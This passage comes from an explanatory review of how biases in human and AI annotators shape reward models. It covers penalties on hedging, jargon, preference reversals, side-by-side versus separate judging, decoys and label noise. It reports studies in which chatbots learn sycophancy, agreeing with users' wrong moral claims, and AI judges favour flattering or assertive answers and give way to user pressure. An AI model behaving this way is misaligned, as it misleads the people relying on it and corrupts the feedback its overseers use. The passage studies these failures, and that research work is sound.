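A penalty for doubt teaches chatbots to drop "I'm not sure, but" and state the rest plainly. Readers then take the plain statement as confident. In another part of the study, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements that expressed certainty, but on hedged statements only about 10% of the time. If annotators rewarded extra certainty rather than penalizing doubt, chatbots would learn to add phrases like "I'm 100% sure", which developers could easily find and remove.

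The open reward model had learned a much stronger pattern than the small differences in its training data would suggest. On average, it scored plain statements 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. But these scores were for openings such as "I think it's", without the answer that would normally follow, so the gaps may be different for complete answers.

Some of the penalty for hedging may be deserved, because the chatbots in the study were right less often when they expressed doubt. Annotators may have rejected some hedged texts for being wrong, and the comparison of chosen and rejected texts didn't control for accuracy.

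Hedges help readers only when they appear in the right places. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which an AI placed puzzle pieces on a person's instructions. The participants had to say whether they would accept each move. One group could see the AI's board. The others couldn't, and each of them saw only one of these kinds of message:

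| What the AI's messages contained | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 78% | 79% |
| Added description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| Description, and hedges where the AI reported being unsure | 50% | 60% |

The hedges in the third row were very useful, but the researchers could place them only because they knew which moves were wrong. When the hedges were based on the AI's own uncertainty, people became more suspicious of correct moves too. An annotator who always penalises hedges would teach a chatbot to leave out useful warnings, and always rewarding them would encourage useless ones.

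AI judges can penalise hedges as well. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, a 2025 benchmark of AI hiring evaluations, seven language models scored answers to job-interview questions. All seven scored hedged answers, such as "I think one of my strengths is problem-solving", lower on average than confident versions, by 0.41 to 1.30 points.

The preference for confident wording reverses when AI judges assess descriptions of images. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset of answers about pictures rated by GPT-4V, keeping only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 15%. The preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges, such as "appears to be", as the rejected ones. But 60.6% of preferred answers had at least one hedge, compared with 55.5% of rejected answers, so much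 of the difference came from answers that hedged repeatedly.

The researchers then trained a model on preferences of this kind with Direct Preference Optimization. It used 2.3 times as many hedges as before.

To test whether wording had an effect, Liang and colleagues rewrote 96 answers to add hedging, without changing what the answers claimed about the picture. Three newer AI judges scored the rewritten answers slightly higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points. However, the rewrites also added an opening phrase and a sentence of filler, so hedging may not have caused the increase.

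The setting may explain why the results differ. A judge looking for invented objects in a description has reason to favour "there appears to be a dog" over "there is a dog", because the hedged version is harder to call false. In a job interview, the same caution can suggest that the candidate doesn't know the subject. The studies also had different kinds of judges, since most of the data Zhou and colleagues examined came from people.

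None of these studies had people choose between a plain and a hedged version of the same answer. Such an experiment could include both right and wrong answers. Annotators who judge hedging well should prefer the plain version when the answer is right and the hedged one when it is wrong. Annotators who prefer the plain version in both cases either dislike doubt or can't tell which answers are wrong. Asking them to judge the accuracy of each answer would help show which.

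### Jargon and vagueness

Jargon and vague claims can also make errors hard to spot. Readers can't easily check a claim if they don't know its technical terms, and a statement like "exercise supports health" is too general to be wrong. A hedged claim, unlike a vague one, can still be specific enough to check. For example, "the dose may be 20 mg, but check the label" gives the reader a figure to check, while "doses vary with individual needs" doesn't.

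Complicated language doesn't always mislead people. Hosking and colleagues told models to write either like an expert or as if to a child. Crowd workers marked factual errors at about the same rate in the expert-style answers (4.4%) and the simple ones (5.1%), while a careful check found errors in 18.6% and 25.0%, respectively. The crowd workers missed most of the errors in both styles, but they didn't miss more in the complex answers.

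*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested how jargon, vagueness, flattery, length and lists affect how people and models judge answers. For each cue, a language model rewrote answers to add more of it while trying to keep everything else the same, then rewrote the results to take the cue back out. The study compared these two rewrites with each other so that any quirks of machine rewriting would appear in both. For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which answer won.

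The models chose the exaggerated versions much more often than people did. Across the five cues, the models' choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half of the time, which is worse than chance. On average, having more of a cue correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at 0.36 with a reward model's.

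Reward models score jargon higher partly because of their training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, annotators chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. This slight preference was weaker in the controlled rewrites. Perhaps answers with technical terms often show more expertise, and annotators were rewarding the expertise. A reward model that learned to reward the terms themselves would then also reward jargon that adds nothing.

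### Agreeing with the user

Chatbots can also win votes by agreeing with users or praising them, which researchers call sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with leading questions, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical techniques. People chose the more sycophantic answer only about half the time. Three language models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75–85% of the time, while the reward models chose it about as often as people did.

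People may still be swayed by flattery. Some of the rewrites were very obvious, with phrases such as "your insightful question", and subtler agreement might work better. The test also covered only single questions in English.

Real preference data contain less extreme examples. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to measure how much answers in three human datasets agreed with the user. The model's judgments matched the majority of three people on 92% of 299 test examples. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

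| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, both answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, people preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The more agreeable answers may also have been better in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of agreement.

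Agreeing with a correct claim is good behaviour, so the first two rows of the table needn't reflect a bias. The last row is more worrying for Chatbot Arena, where the preference for agreement was strongest when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Its voters judged answers to their own questions. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers only imagined that they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. These differences in who judged the answers, and why, may explain why the results differ, but the datasets also contain different questions and answers.

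If most users in the data make correct claims, annotators will often have good reason to prefer agreement, but the reward model may learn to favour agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out this risk and recommend checking whether a dataset contains enough cases in which the chatbot should correct the user.

The instructions given to AI annotators can introduce a similar problem. The same researchers chose values that seemed likely to reward sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony, had a language model turn them into grading rules, and trained a small chatbot on the resulting scores. The chatbot agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the rules emphasised these values than when they played them down.

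### Disliking disagreement

People may react more strongly to disagreement than to extra praise, much as annotators penalised doubt without rewarding extra certainty. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had about 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and about 200 others get feedback on emails. One version had no special instructions, one put accuracy above agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees.

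When simulated users repeatedly pushed the chatbot towards wrong answers, the version that put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. But people rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The sycophantic versions didn't get significantly higher ratings than the one without special instructions, perhaps because that one already agreed with users most of the time.

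Each participant rated only one version, so Naveed and Fain didn't test whether people would make the same choice in a comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer. In one of its studies, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and then picked the one they most wanted to continue talking to. The sycophantic AI was picked by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected from an even split, so it still appealed to people who had tried the alternatives.

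People who chose the sycophantic AI were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it had given the most useful advice. Wanting a pleasant conversation isn't an error, and an annotator who has to choose the better answer might decide differently. Still, judgments of how pleasant and how useful an AI is can influence each other. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had a live conversation with a sycophantic AI trusted its performance about 8% more than people who talked to a non-sycophantic one.

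An adviser's agreement with you can be a sensible reason to trust them if you both judge independently. Suppose you answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. An independent adviser who is right 90% of the time will agree with you on 66% of questions, while one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. The better adviser agrees with you more often, so you can learn something about the advisers without knowing the answers. But an adviser who repeats your opinion will agree every time and be right only 70% of the time.

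In nine experiments, reported in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, Jaquiery and Yeung (2024) gave people advice from two computerised advisers on questions that involved counting dots or dating historical events, then let them choose which adviser to consult. Without feedback, people could tell good advisers from bad ones to some extent, but they also favoured advisers who agreed with them. When one adviser was accurate and the other agreeable, their preferences varied widely. People who had learned the correct answers during the first stage overwhelmingly chose the accurate adviser.

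## Distortions that comparison introduces

Ranking can also introduce errors of its own, because comparing two items is a different task from scoring each one. People can prefer one item when they see the two together but score the other higher when they judge each alone.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In a preference reversal, a person prefers A to B when asked one way and B to A when asked another. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the classic case in 1971. They offered people a safer bet, with a good chance of a modest prize, and a riskier bet, with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. David Grether and Charles Plott expected the reversal to disappear with stronger incentives and stricter controls, but in 1979 they found that it persisted.

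Bateman, Day and colleagues (*Can ranking techniques elicit robust values?*, 2007) repeated the test in the same experiments they used to study the common ratio effect. One pair of bets offered a 95% chance of £8 or a 30% chance of £25, which are worth £7.60 and £7.50 on average. Of 116 people, 81 chose the safer bet. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 36 of those 81 set a higher price for the riskier one. Of the 35 who chose the riskier bet, only 6 set a higher price for the safer one.

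Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, group the explanations into three families. In the first, people use different shortcuts for pricing and choosing. When naming a price, they may start from the prize, which is £25 for the riskier bet and £8 for the safer one, and adjust downwards too little. When choosing, they may think more about the chance of winning anything at all, which favours the safer bet.

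The second explanation is that people don't know exactly what a bet is worth to them. Any price above £8 for the safer bet is obviously wrong, but a price of £12 for the riskier bet isn't. People who pick a roughly plausible price will therefore tend to price the riskier bet higher.

In the third, people's preferences are actually circular. Someone might prefer the riskier bet to a sure £7, the sure £7 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the riskier one. This person would report both prices and the choice accurately, but would have no consistent order of preference.

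To test these explanations, Loomes and Pogrebna inferred the value of each bet from repeated choices between the bet and various sure amounts. Preference reversals were common when the same people named prices directly, but with the inferred values they mostly disappeared, and those that remained were small. People's choices were therefore largely consistent, and asking for a price caused most of the reversals. This counts in favour of comparisons, although people can choose consistently and still give too much weight to the chance of winning.

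### Ranking the bets

A full ranking can also yield prices if it includes sure amounts of money. If someone ranks a bet below a sure £8 and above a sure £7, Bateman and colleagues count it as worth £7.50. The table compares prices that people stated with prices inferred from their rankings. "Usual" means that someone chose the safer bet but valued the riskier one more, and "opposite" means that they chose the riskier bet but valued the safer one more.

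| Safer bet | Riskier bet | Stated prices: usual / opposite | Ranking: usual / opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance of £12 | 10% chance of £60 | 42 / 6 | 28 / 8 |
| 85% chance of £10 | 15% chance of £45 | 35 / 4 | 16 / 12 |
| 90% chance of £9 | 20% chance of £35 | 26 / 10 | 22 / 12 |
| 95% chance of £8 | 30% chance of £25 | 36 / 6 | 31 / 2 |

Across the four pairs, the usual reversal fell from 26% of cases to 17%. The improvement was uneven because ranking introduced its own distortion. People ranked the safer bets in one set and the riskier bets in another, and a bet's inferred price depended on which other bets were in its set.

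Two bets appeared in both sets. People valued one of them, a 40% chance of £18, at £5.80 on average when most of the other bets were better and at £8.64 when most were worse. Of 154 people, 121 valued it more highly in the weaker set. Each of those 121 ranked the bet above some sure amount in the weaker set and below the same amount in the stronger one, so the surrounding bets reversed the order of two unchanged options.

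Psychologists call this a range-frequency effect, because the value people give an item depends partly on its place among the others. The procedure may have strengthened the effect, because people first ranked the ten bets and then inserted the sure amounts, so a bet near the top of a weak set could easily end up above most of the money. In a second experiment, where people ranked bets and sure amounts together from the start, the largest shift was £1.67. This was less than 18% of the bet's average value, compared with 36–40% in the first experiment.

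Bateman and colleagues then compared safer and riskier bets from sets in which all the other bets were the same. The usual reversal occurred in just under 10% of cases and the opposite reversal in about 6%. In earlier studies, the usual reversal had averaged 28%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the second experiment used new bets and didn't ask anyone to state a price. Some of its pairs were also so lopsided that nearly everyone agreed about them, which left little room for reversals.

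Ranking had a similar benefit for decisions about health. Oliver (2006), in *Further evidence of preference reversals*, asked people about different distributions of life expectancy and found that values inferred from a ranking conflicted with choices less often and less systematically than directly stated values did. Oliver (2013), in *Testing the rate of preference reversal in personal and social decision-making*, found that such preference reversals were systematic in treatment decisions people made for themselves and in those they made for people in their care.

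Changing the other items in a set doesn't always change how people order the items that stay. In a study of road injuries that Bateman and colleagues describe, people ranked nine descriptions, from normal health to death, and then scored them. Three injuries appeared in every set. They got lower scores when the other injuries were milder, but their order stayed the same. The other items may matter more when people weigh a gamble against sure money, because that is harder than seeing which of two injuries is worse. In the second experiment with bets, the set affected the values of some riskier bets but had no significant effect on the safer ones, which are more like sure money.

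When an annotator ranks nine chatbot answers, the rest of the set may affect the order of some pairs but not others. If one answer makes two factual errors and another makes only one of them, their order should hold whatever else is in the set. The other seven answers could easily influence the order, though, when one answer is accurate but dull and the other is charming but vague.

### Judging one option or two

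Seeing two options together rather than separately can reverse which one people value more, even when they give the same kind of response. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, while students who saw only one tended to offer more when it was the smaller dictionary.

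Hsee argues that features that are hard to judge alone carry more weight when people compare two options than when they see only one. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, for example, but a torn cover looks bad even on its own.

To test this idea, Hsee described two job candidates to 112 students. Both candidates had graduated from the students' university. One had an average grade of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in a fictional computer language called KY. The other had a 3.0 but had written 70 programs. The students said they understood the grades much better than the programming experience. When they saw only one candidate, they offered a higher salary if that candidate had the better grades. When they saw both, they tended to offer more to the experienced one, although the evidence for this preference was weaker.

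In both experiments, people named an amount of money whether they saw one option or two. Nobody asked them to rank the options, but seeing both together changed which one received the higher amount. If annotators rate two answers side by side, their ratings may therefore share some of the strengths and weaknesses of a comparison.

In some cases, judging options separately clearly leads to a mistake. Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact dinnerware pieces more than a set that contained the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones, and a few broken ones. The second set is better because its owner could throw away the broken pieces and still have 31 intact ones. People also valued an overfilled cup of ice cream more than an underfilled cup that contained more ice cream. Both preferences reversed when people saw the options side by side.

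A replication with 403 participants, *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* (2023), mostly supported these findings. In the three experiments it repeated, people again valued the smaller option more when each saw only one. The replicators' conference talk, SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), reports gaps between the groups of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the original. The evidence that people prefer the larger option when they see both was weaker, so the bias seems better established than its removal by comparison.

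Many features of chatbot answers are hard to judge when an annotator sees only one answer. Suppose someone asks which documents they need for a visa, and an answer lists six of the nine. An annotator who doesn't know the rules may think the list is complete and give it a 6 out of 7. If the annotator also sees an answer that lists all nine, the difference is obvious. They can't tell from the lists alone whether the three extra documents are required, but they now have a reason to check.

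### Differences that matter only side by side

The same sensitivity can make trivial differences look important. Most users read only one answer, so they may never notice a difference that decides a comparison. Christopher Hsee and Jiao Zhang called this distinction bias in 2004. They argued that people often choose between options side by side but then live with only one, and that they overestimate how much the difference will affect their happiness.

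Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. In one, people imagined having written a book and predicted how happy they would be with its sales. Predicted happiness differed more between 80 and 160 copies, and between 160 and 240, when people saw several figures together than when each person saw only one. People who saw the figures together didn't exaggerate differences in kind in the same way. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a database of replications, classifies the overall outcome as mixed.

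This exaggeration can reverse a ranking when two answers differ in several ways. Suppose one answer offers ten packing tips and another offers eight but explains them better. For a reader who sees only one answer, the better explanations are worth 0.5 and the two extra tips are worth 0.2, so the shorter list leads by 0.3. An annotator who compares the lists notices the difference in count and values the extra tips at 0.8. The longer list now leads by 0.3, and under the Bradley-Terry model it wins 57% of comparisons instead of 43%.

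When people judge options differently side by side than one at a time, it isn't always clear which judgment is distorted. In a study by Max Bazerman and colleagues that Hsee describes, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. Most people preferred the first when they saw the two side by side, but most preferred the equal split when they rated the settlements one at a time. Comparing the two may have helped people see that they would be giving up $100 out of envy, or it may have distracted them from fairness, which they would care about later.

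Some effects of viewing options together cancel in a ranking because they apply to both options. Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* reports six experiments by Hsee and France Leclerc in which products better than people's usual reference point looked more attractive alone, while worse products looked more attractive together. If two good answers each lose half a point because they appear together, their order stays the same. The loss would matter only if annotators could reject both answers or compared the scores with those from separate ratings.

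### The most important attribute

Choosing can also lead people to rely too heavily on the attribute they consider most important. The option that is best on that attribute is easy to pick and to justify afterwards. Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic called this the prominence effect in 1988, when they compared choice with matching, a task in which people fill in a missing value to make two options equally good.

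Suppose answer X scores 7 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and answer Y scores 6 for accuracy and 7 for clarity. In a matching task, an annotator says X would need a clarity score of 6 to be as good as Y. X scores only 4, which implies that the annotator values Y more. But when asked to choose between the two, the same annotator may pick X because they consider accuracy more important. A reward model trained on such choices would learn to accept a large loss of clarity for a small gain in accuracy.

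The annotator may still be right to put accuracy first if a small mistake could do serious harm. The prominence effect is a difference between choice and matching, which requires people to state a trade-off. Annotators who give ratings don't have to state one, so their ratings could show some of the same tendency.

### Third options and circles

Adding a third option can change how people rank the other two. Suppose A is accurate but terse, and B is clear but less accurate. C is as terse as A and slightly less accurate than A, so A is clearly better than C, while B and C are hard to compare. In a decoy effect, adding C makes A more attractive relative to B, perhaps because people now have a simple reason to pick A.

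Full rankings of chatbot answers could easily contain decoys, because a chatbot that answers the same question nine times often produces close variants. If developers split the ranking into pairs, the label "A is better than B" doesn't record that a third answer, C, was present. The Plackett-Luce model doesn't account for the effect of decoys either, because it assumes that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is in the set.

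In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a third answer affects how a judge orders the other two. Two Llama 3 models each ranked answers A, B and C, and then A, B and D. With the changing answer in last place, the smaller model reversed its order of A and B in 10.5% of cases and the larger one in 7.1%. With the changing answer in first place, the figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. Most of these third answers weren't designed as decoys, so the test measures sensitivity to the set of answers in general. Some reversals could also be ordinary inconsistency, which ranking the same set twice would reveal.

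Pairwise comparisons avoid third options, but they allow preferences to form a circle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The same two models produced circles in 10.8% and 7.6% of cases respectively. Random errors can produce this many. If three answers have values of 2, 1 and 0 and errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, 13% of such sets will contain a circle. To show a systematic cause, researchers must at least find more circles in one direction than in the other. Loomes and Pogrebna describe a 1991 experiment with bets that found this imbalance, but other researchers suggested that random errors could explain it too.

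Pairwise preferences can form a circle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A full ranking rules out circles, but it doesn't show which of the three preferences was wrong. Bradley-Terry scores can't represent a circle either. If each of these wins happens 60% of the time, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison, so all three preferences are lost.

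### First and second place

Comparing two items can introduce order bias because one has to come first. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people read or listen to pairs of chatbot answers and rate each answer from 1 to 100. People favoured the second answer by an estimated 2.6 points, and the effect was about the same in text and audio. Presenting the answers one after the other may have strengthened the effect. In the French arena votes, position made almost no difference.

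Position matters less than length or tone if developers shuffle the answers, because an answer keeps its length and tone when its position changes. Suppose answer A is worth 1 more than answer B, and whichever answer comes second gets a bonus of 0.5. A wins 82% of comparisons when it comes second and 62% when it comes first. If each order occurs half the time, A wins 72% overall, close to the 73% it would win without the bonus. But a new chatbot whose answers always came second would get the bonus every time, which would give it a lasting advantage.

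### Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers

The most direct evidence on chatbot answers comes from Bansal and colleagues, who found that ratings and comparisons disagreed in about 59% of 500 human cases (the paper's introduction says 58%). Most of these mismatches involve ties. Annotators could call two answers equal in a comparison, and the researchers counted equal ratings as a tie. The table breaks down the results, and its last column shows what the same shares of ties and wins would produce if ratings and comparisons were unrelated.

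| Result | Observed | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods gave a tie | 13% | 13% |
| Both gave the same winner | 27% | 20% |
| One gave a tie, the other a winner | 45% | 47% |
| The methods gave opposite winners | 14% | 20% |

The two methods agreed on 41% of all pairs, not much better than the 33% expected from unrelated judgments. When both named a winner, they agreed 66% of the time. Many of the answers were probably close in quality, and small errors can easily change the result of a close comparison. Pairs with the same winner under both methods differed by 1.58 rating points on average, compared with 1.28 for pairs with opposite winners.

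Several features of the study made ties more common in ratings than in comparisons. The rating scale had only seven steps, and people put about 80% of the answers in the top three. To analyse agreement, the researchers averaged three people's ratings and rounded the result, which hides small differences. They also instructed annotators on the comparison form to use the tie option sparingly. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, which used a 100-point slider, people who declared a tie still rated the two answers 3 to 4 points apart on average. Most gaps of that size would disappear on a seven-point scale.

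Thirteen annotators rated the answers and thirteen others compared them, so some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons reflects different tastes or standards. The disagreement therefore doesn't show that 59%, or even 14%, of preferences changed within the same person.

Bansal and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons to what people look for. According to their abstract, annotators rate denser answers higher but prefer accurate ones in comparisons. Hsee's theory may explain this. An error may be hard to spot in one answer but easier to spot when a second answer contradicts it, while a dense answer looks impressive by itself.

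The evidence for this difference is thin. It comes from annotators' explanations for a small set of answers, and one of the main examples contradicts it. In that example, annotators judged two attempts at a fill-in-the-blank question that had to follow a long list of rules. Two of the three who compared the attempts chose the denser one, and one of them called the other "kind of boring". The raters gave the denser attempt a 2 and the other a 4, because the denser one broke more of the rules. In this case, the raters kept closer to the instructions, while most of the annotators who compared the attempts preferred the livelier text.

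Length doesn't explain the disagreement. In the human comparisons, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and longer answers didn't get higher ratings. But these were short answers from one small model, so the result doesn't contradict the length bias found elsewhere.

A further test suggests that seeing two answers together matters more than whether annotators rate them or choose between them. Bansal and colleagues had annotators view two answers together and rate each from 1 to 7. The order of these ratings disagreed with that of the separate ratings in 58% of 500 cases, about as often as the comparisons had. Ties and noise probably contributed here too, but both sets of ratings used the same scale.

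The choice of method also affected the finished system, since each reward model did better than the other when people judged by the method that had produced its training data. This advantage could have come from the different ways of training on scores and on pairs, so Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs and trained both models with the same formula. The comparison-trained model still led by 47.3% to 45% when GPT-3.5 compared answers, and the ratings-trained model led by 46% to 42% when GPT-3.5 rated them. The two kinds of feedback therefore seem to contain different information.

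### Distracting features

Tripathi and colleagues found that comparing answers made language model judges more susceptible to superficial cues, although comparison should help against such cues if it draws attention to accuracy. They used four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges, and answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in areas such as writing and mathematics. Each judge first picked the better of two answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more complicated or more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts and errors unchanged. The judge then evaluated the pair again.

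The rewritten answer overtook its rival in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only about 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer separately. The three styles had almost the same effect, and larger judges weren't clearly more resistant than smaller ones.

In a second test, both answers followed the same three formatting rules, such as writing exactly three paragraphs, and differed only in style. Tripathi and colleagues told the judges to consider only the rules. Judges that scored the answers separately gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases. Judges that compared them declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the instructions allowed ties, and they often favoured the more stylish answer.

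On a scale with few steps, style can change comparisons more often than scores even if it influences both kinds of judgment equally. Suppose A is worth 6, B is worth 5.8, and an assertive tone adds 0.4 to B. On a whole-number scale, both answers get a 6 with or without the tone. A comparison picks A without the tone and B with it. The whole-number scores are too coarse to show the effect of the tone, but they are also too coarse to show that A was better. Stable scores are therefore not enough to show that a judge resists the influence of style, since giving every answer a 6 would also produce stable scores.

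Insensitivity can't be the whole explanation for why separate scores stay stable. When Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all the rules with one that broke some of them, both comparison and separate scoring usually identified the better answer, especially when the other broke several rules, so the scores were sensitive enough to detect a broken rule. Making the worse answer more assertive sharply lowered the accuracy of comparisons, particularly when that answer broke only one or two rules, but hardly affected the scores.

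A judge that resists style can still judge badly. Tripathi and colleagues also ranked the six chatbots in MT-Bench and rewrote answers from the three lowest. The chatbots rose much more when the judge compared answers than when it scored them separately. But the separate scores had put GPT-4 in the bottom three, below the far weaker Alpaca-13B, so the ranking they kept stable was doubtful to begin with.

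Some of the 35% may also reflect real improvements. A language model's rewrite may make a poor answer clearer without changing the facts, and a judge could be more likely to notice this when comparing answers. A neutral rewrite of the same answers would show how many verdicts change without any added style.

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found that models favored long and authoritative answers more when comparing two answers directly than when judging each one separately. They had the model reason about each answer separately before comparing the two, hoping to combine the strengths of both methods.

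### Why the two studies disagree

Bansal and colleagues link comparisons to accuracy, while Tripathi and colleagues link them to distraction, but the two studies gave judges different kinds of answers to compare. Bansal and colleagues used ordinary answers that often differed in content, so a judge could use one answer to spot an error or omission in the other. Tripathi and colleagues added a difference in style in most of their tests, and a judge who had to name a winner had little else to base the choice on.

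Hsee's theory that comparison gives more weight to whatever is hard to judge alone could explain both results. A factual error is often hard to spot in a single answer, so comparing answers can help reveal it. A judge can count the paragraphs in a single answer, but it is harder to tell how assertive an answer is without another to compare it with. In the formatting test, comparison may therefore have increased the influence of tone more than that of the rules. Neither study tested this explanation.

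The studies also measured different things. Bansal and colleagues counted how often two methods disagreed, with no correct answer to check them against. Tripathi and colleagues counted how often one method changed its verdict after the researchers deliberately altered an answer. A method can have a low rate on either measure and a high rate on the other.

### What model judges can show about people

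A model can rate an answer and then compare it with another without remembering its first verdict, which is nearly impossible for a person. The experiments by Tripathi and colleagues therefore show that changing the method can change how much a cue influences the same judge, which matters for developers who use models as annotators.

The results are much weaker evidence about human annotators than about models. In the controlled rewrites by Bharadwaj and colleagues, models chose answers with exaggerated cues much more often than people did. *Style Over Substance* (2025) replaced a single overall judgment with separate judgments of qualities such as accuracy. The change significantly improved evaluations by language models, especially on accuracy, but not those by crowd workers.

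An assertive tone misleads people even when they score answers separately. The crowd workers in the study by Hosking and colleagues checked each answer separately for errors but missed most of those in assertive answers. The lawyers who judged legal work recovered the intended order better by comparing documents than by scoring them, though the documents' length helped them.

Researchers could test whether comparison makes people more distractible by having the same annotators rate and compare the same answers, some with an added cue and some with a neutral rewrite. The ratings would need a fine scale, because a coarse one could record small effects of the cue as ties. The test would also need pairs with a known factual error, to measure whether comparing answers helps people notice the error more than it draws them to the style.

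## Detecting and correcting the biases that remain

Biases that survive ranking are hard to notice. Annotators may not recognise them in their own choices, and the usual checks on a reward model can miss them.

One possible safeguard is to have annotators explain their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if their choice had been switched. Fifty crowd workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. For ten of the pairs, a new page then showed the answer they had picked and asked why it was better. For four of those ten, the page secretly showed the rejected answer instead. In 91% of these 200 swaps, the participant didn't object.

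One participant picked an answer that traced Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then presented the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as the participant's choice, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness", and had earlier found it at a similar rate when people chose between photographs of faces.

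The swaps came after the choice, so they don't show that the original choices were wrong. The page also showed only one answer, which made a swap harder to spot. In about a third of the swaps, the explanation fitted the answer the participant had chosen, so some people may have remembered their choice without noticing the text had changed. Many pairs were probably close in quality, since participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. Still, if people will defend an answer they rejected, explaining a choice is unlikely to help them catch a mistake.

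An AI judge asked to reconsider may give in to pressure from the user. When Wu calmly but falsely told language models that they had picked the other answer, most of them corrected the claim, since their earlier reply was still in the conversation. But when the user insisted that the other answer was better, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

### What accuracy misses

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it predicts human choices kept out of its training. Wu reversed some of the training labels at random. Reversing 10% of them lowered a small reward model's accuracy on this test by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5.

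The gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved in the small model when about 16% of labels were wrong, and in a larger one when about 33% were. Random errors should have roughly this effect. If 73% of people prefer answer A, reversing a tenth of the labels at random lowers its share to 68%, so A still wins, but by a smaller margin.

With half of the labels reversed, the data contained no information about quality. Using the resulting reward model to pick the best of 64 answers was no better than picking at random, although the scores of the picks kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Longer answers also still tended to score higher.

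Errors in close pairs did far more damage than errors in clear ones. Wu reversed either the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps in reward or the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal, and the small model disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs. That figure was 23% when Wu reversed the clear pairs, which left the signal largely intact.

All of these errors were simulated, and random reversals imitate a shared bias poorly because they favour neither answer. Reversing close pairs imitates one better, since a preference for longer answers changes the order only when the true difference is small enough. But that preference would reverse only the close pairs in which the worse answer is longer, whereas Wu reversed all of them.

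A real shared bias could be even harder to detect, because it would also affect the test labels, and a reward model that had learned the bias would therefore score higher on them.

### Why comparisons can't identify a shared bias

Even unlimited comparisons can't show whether annotators pick long answers for the extra detail or because the amount of text impresses them.

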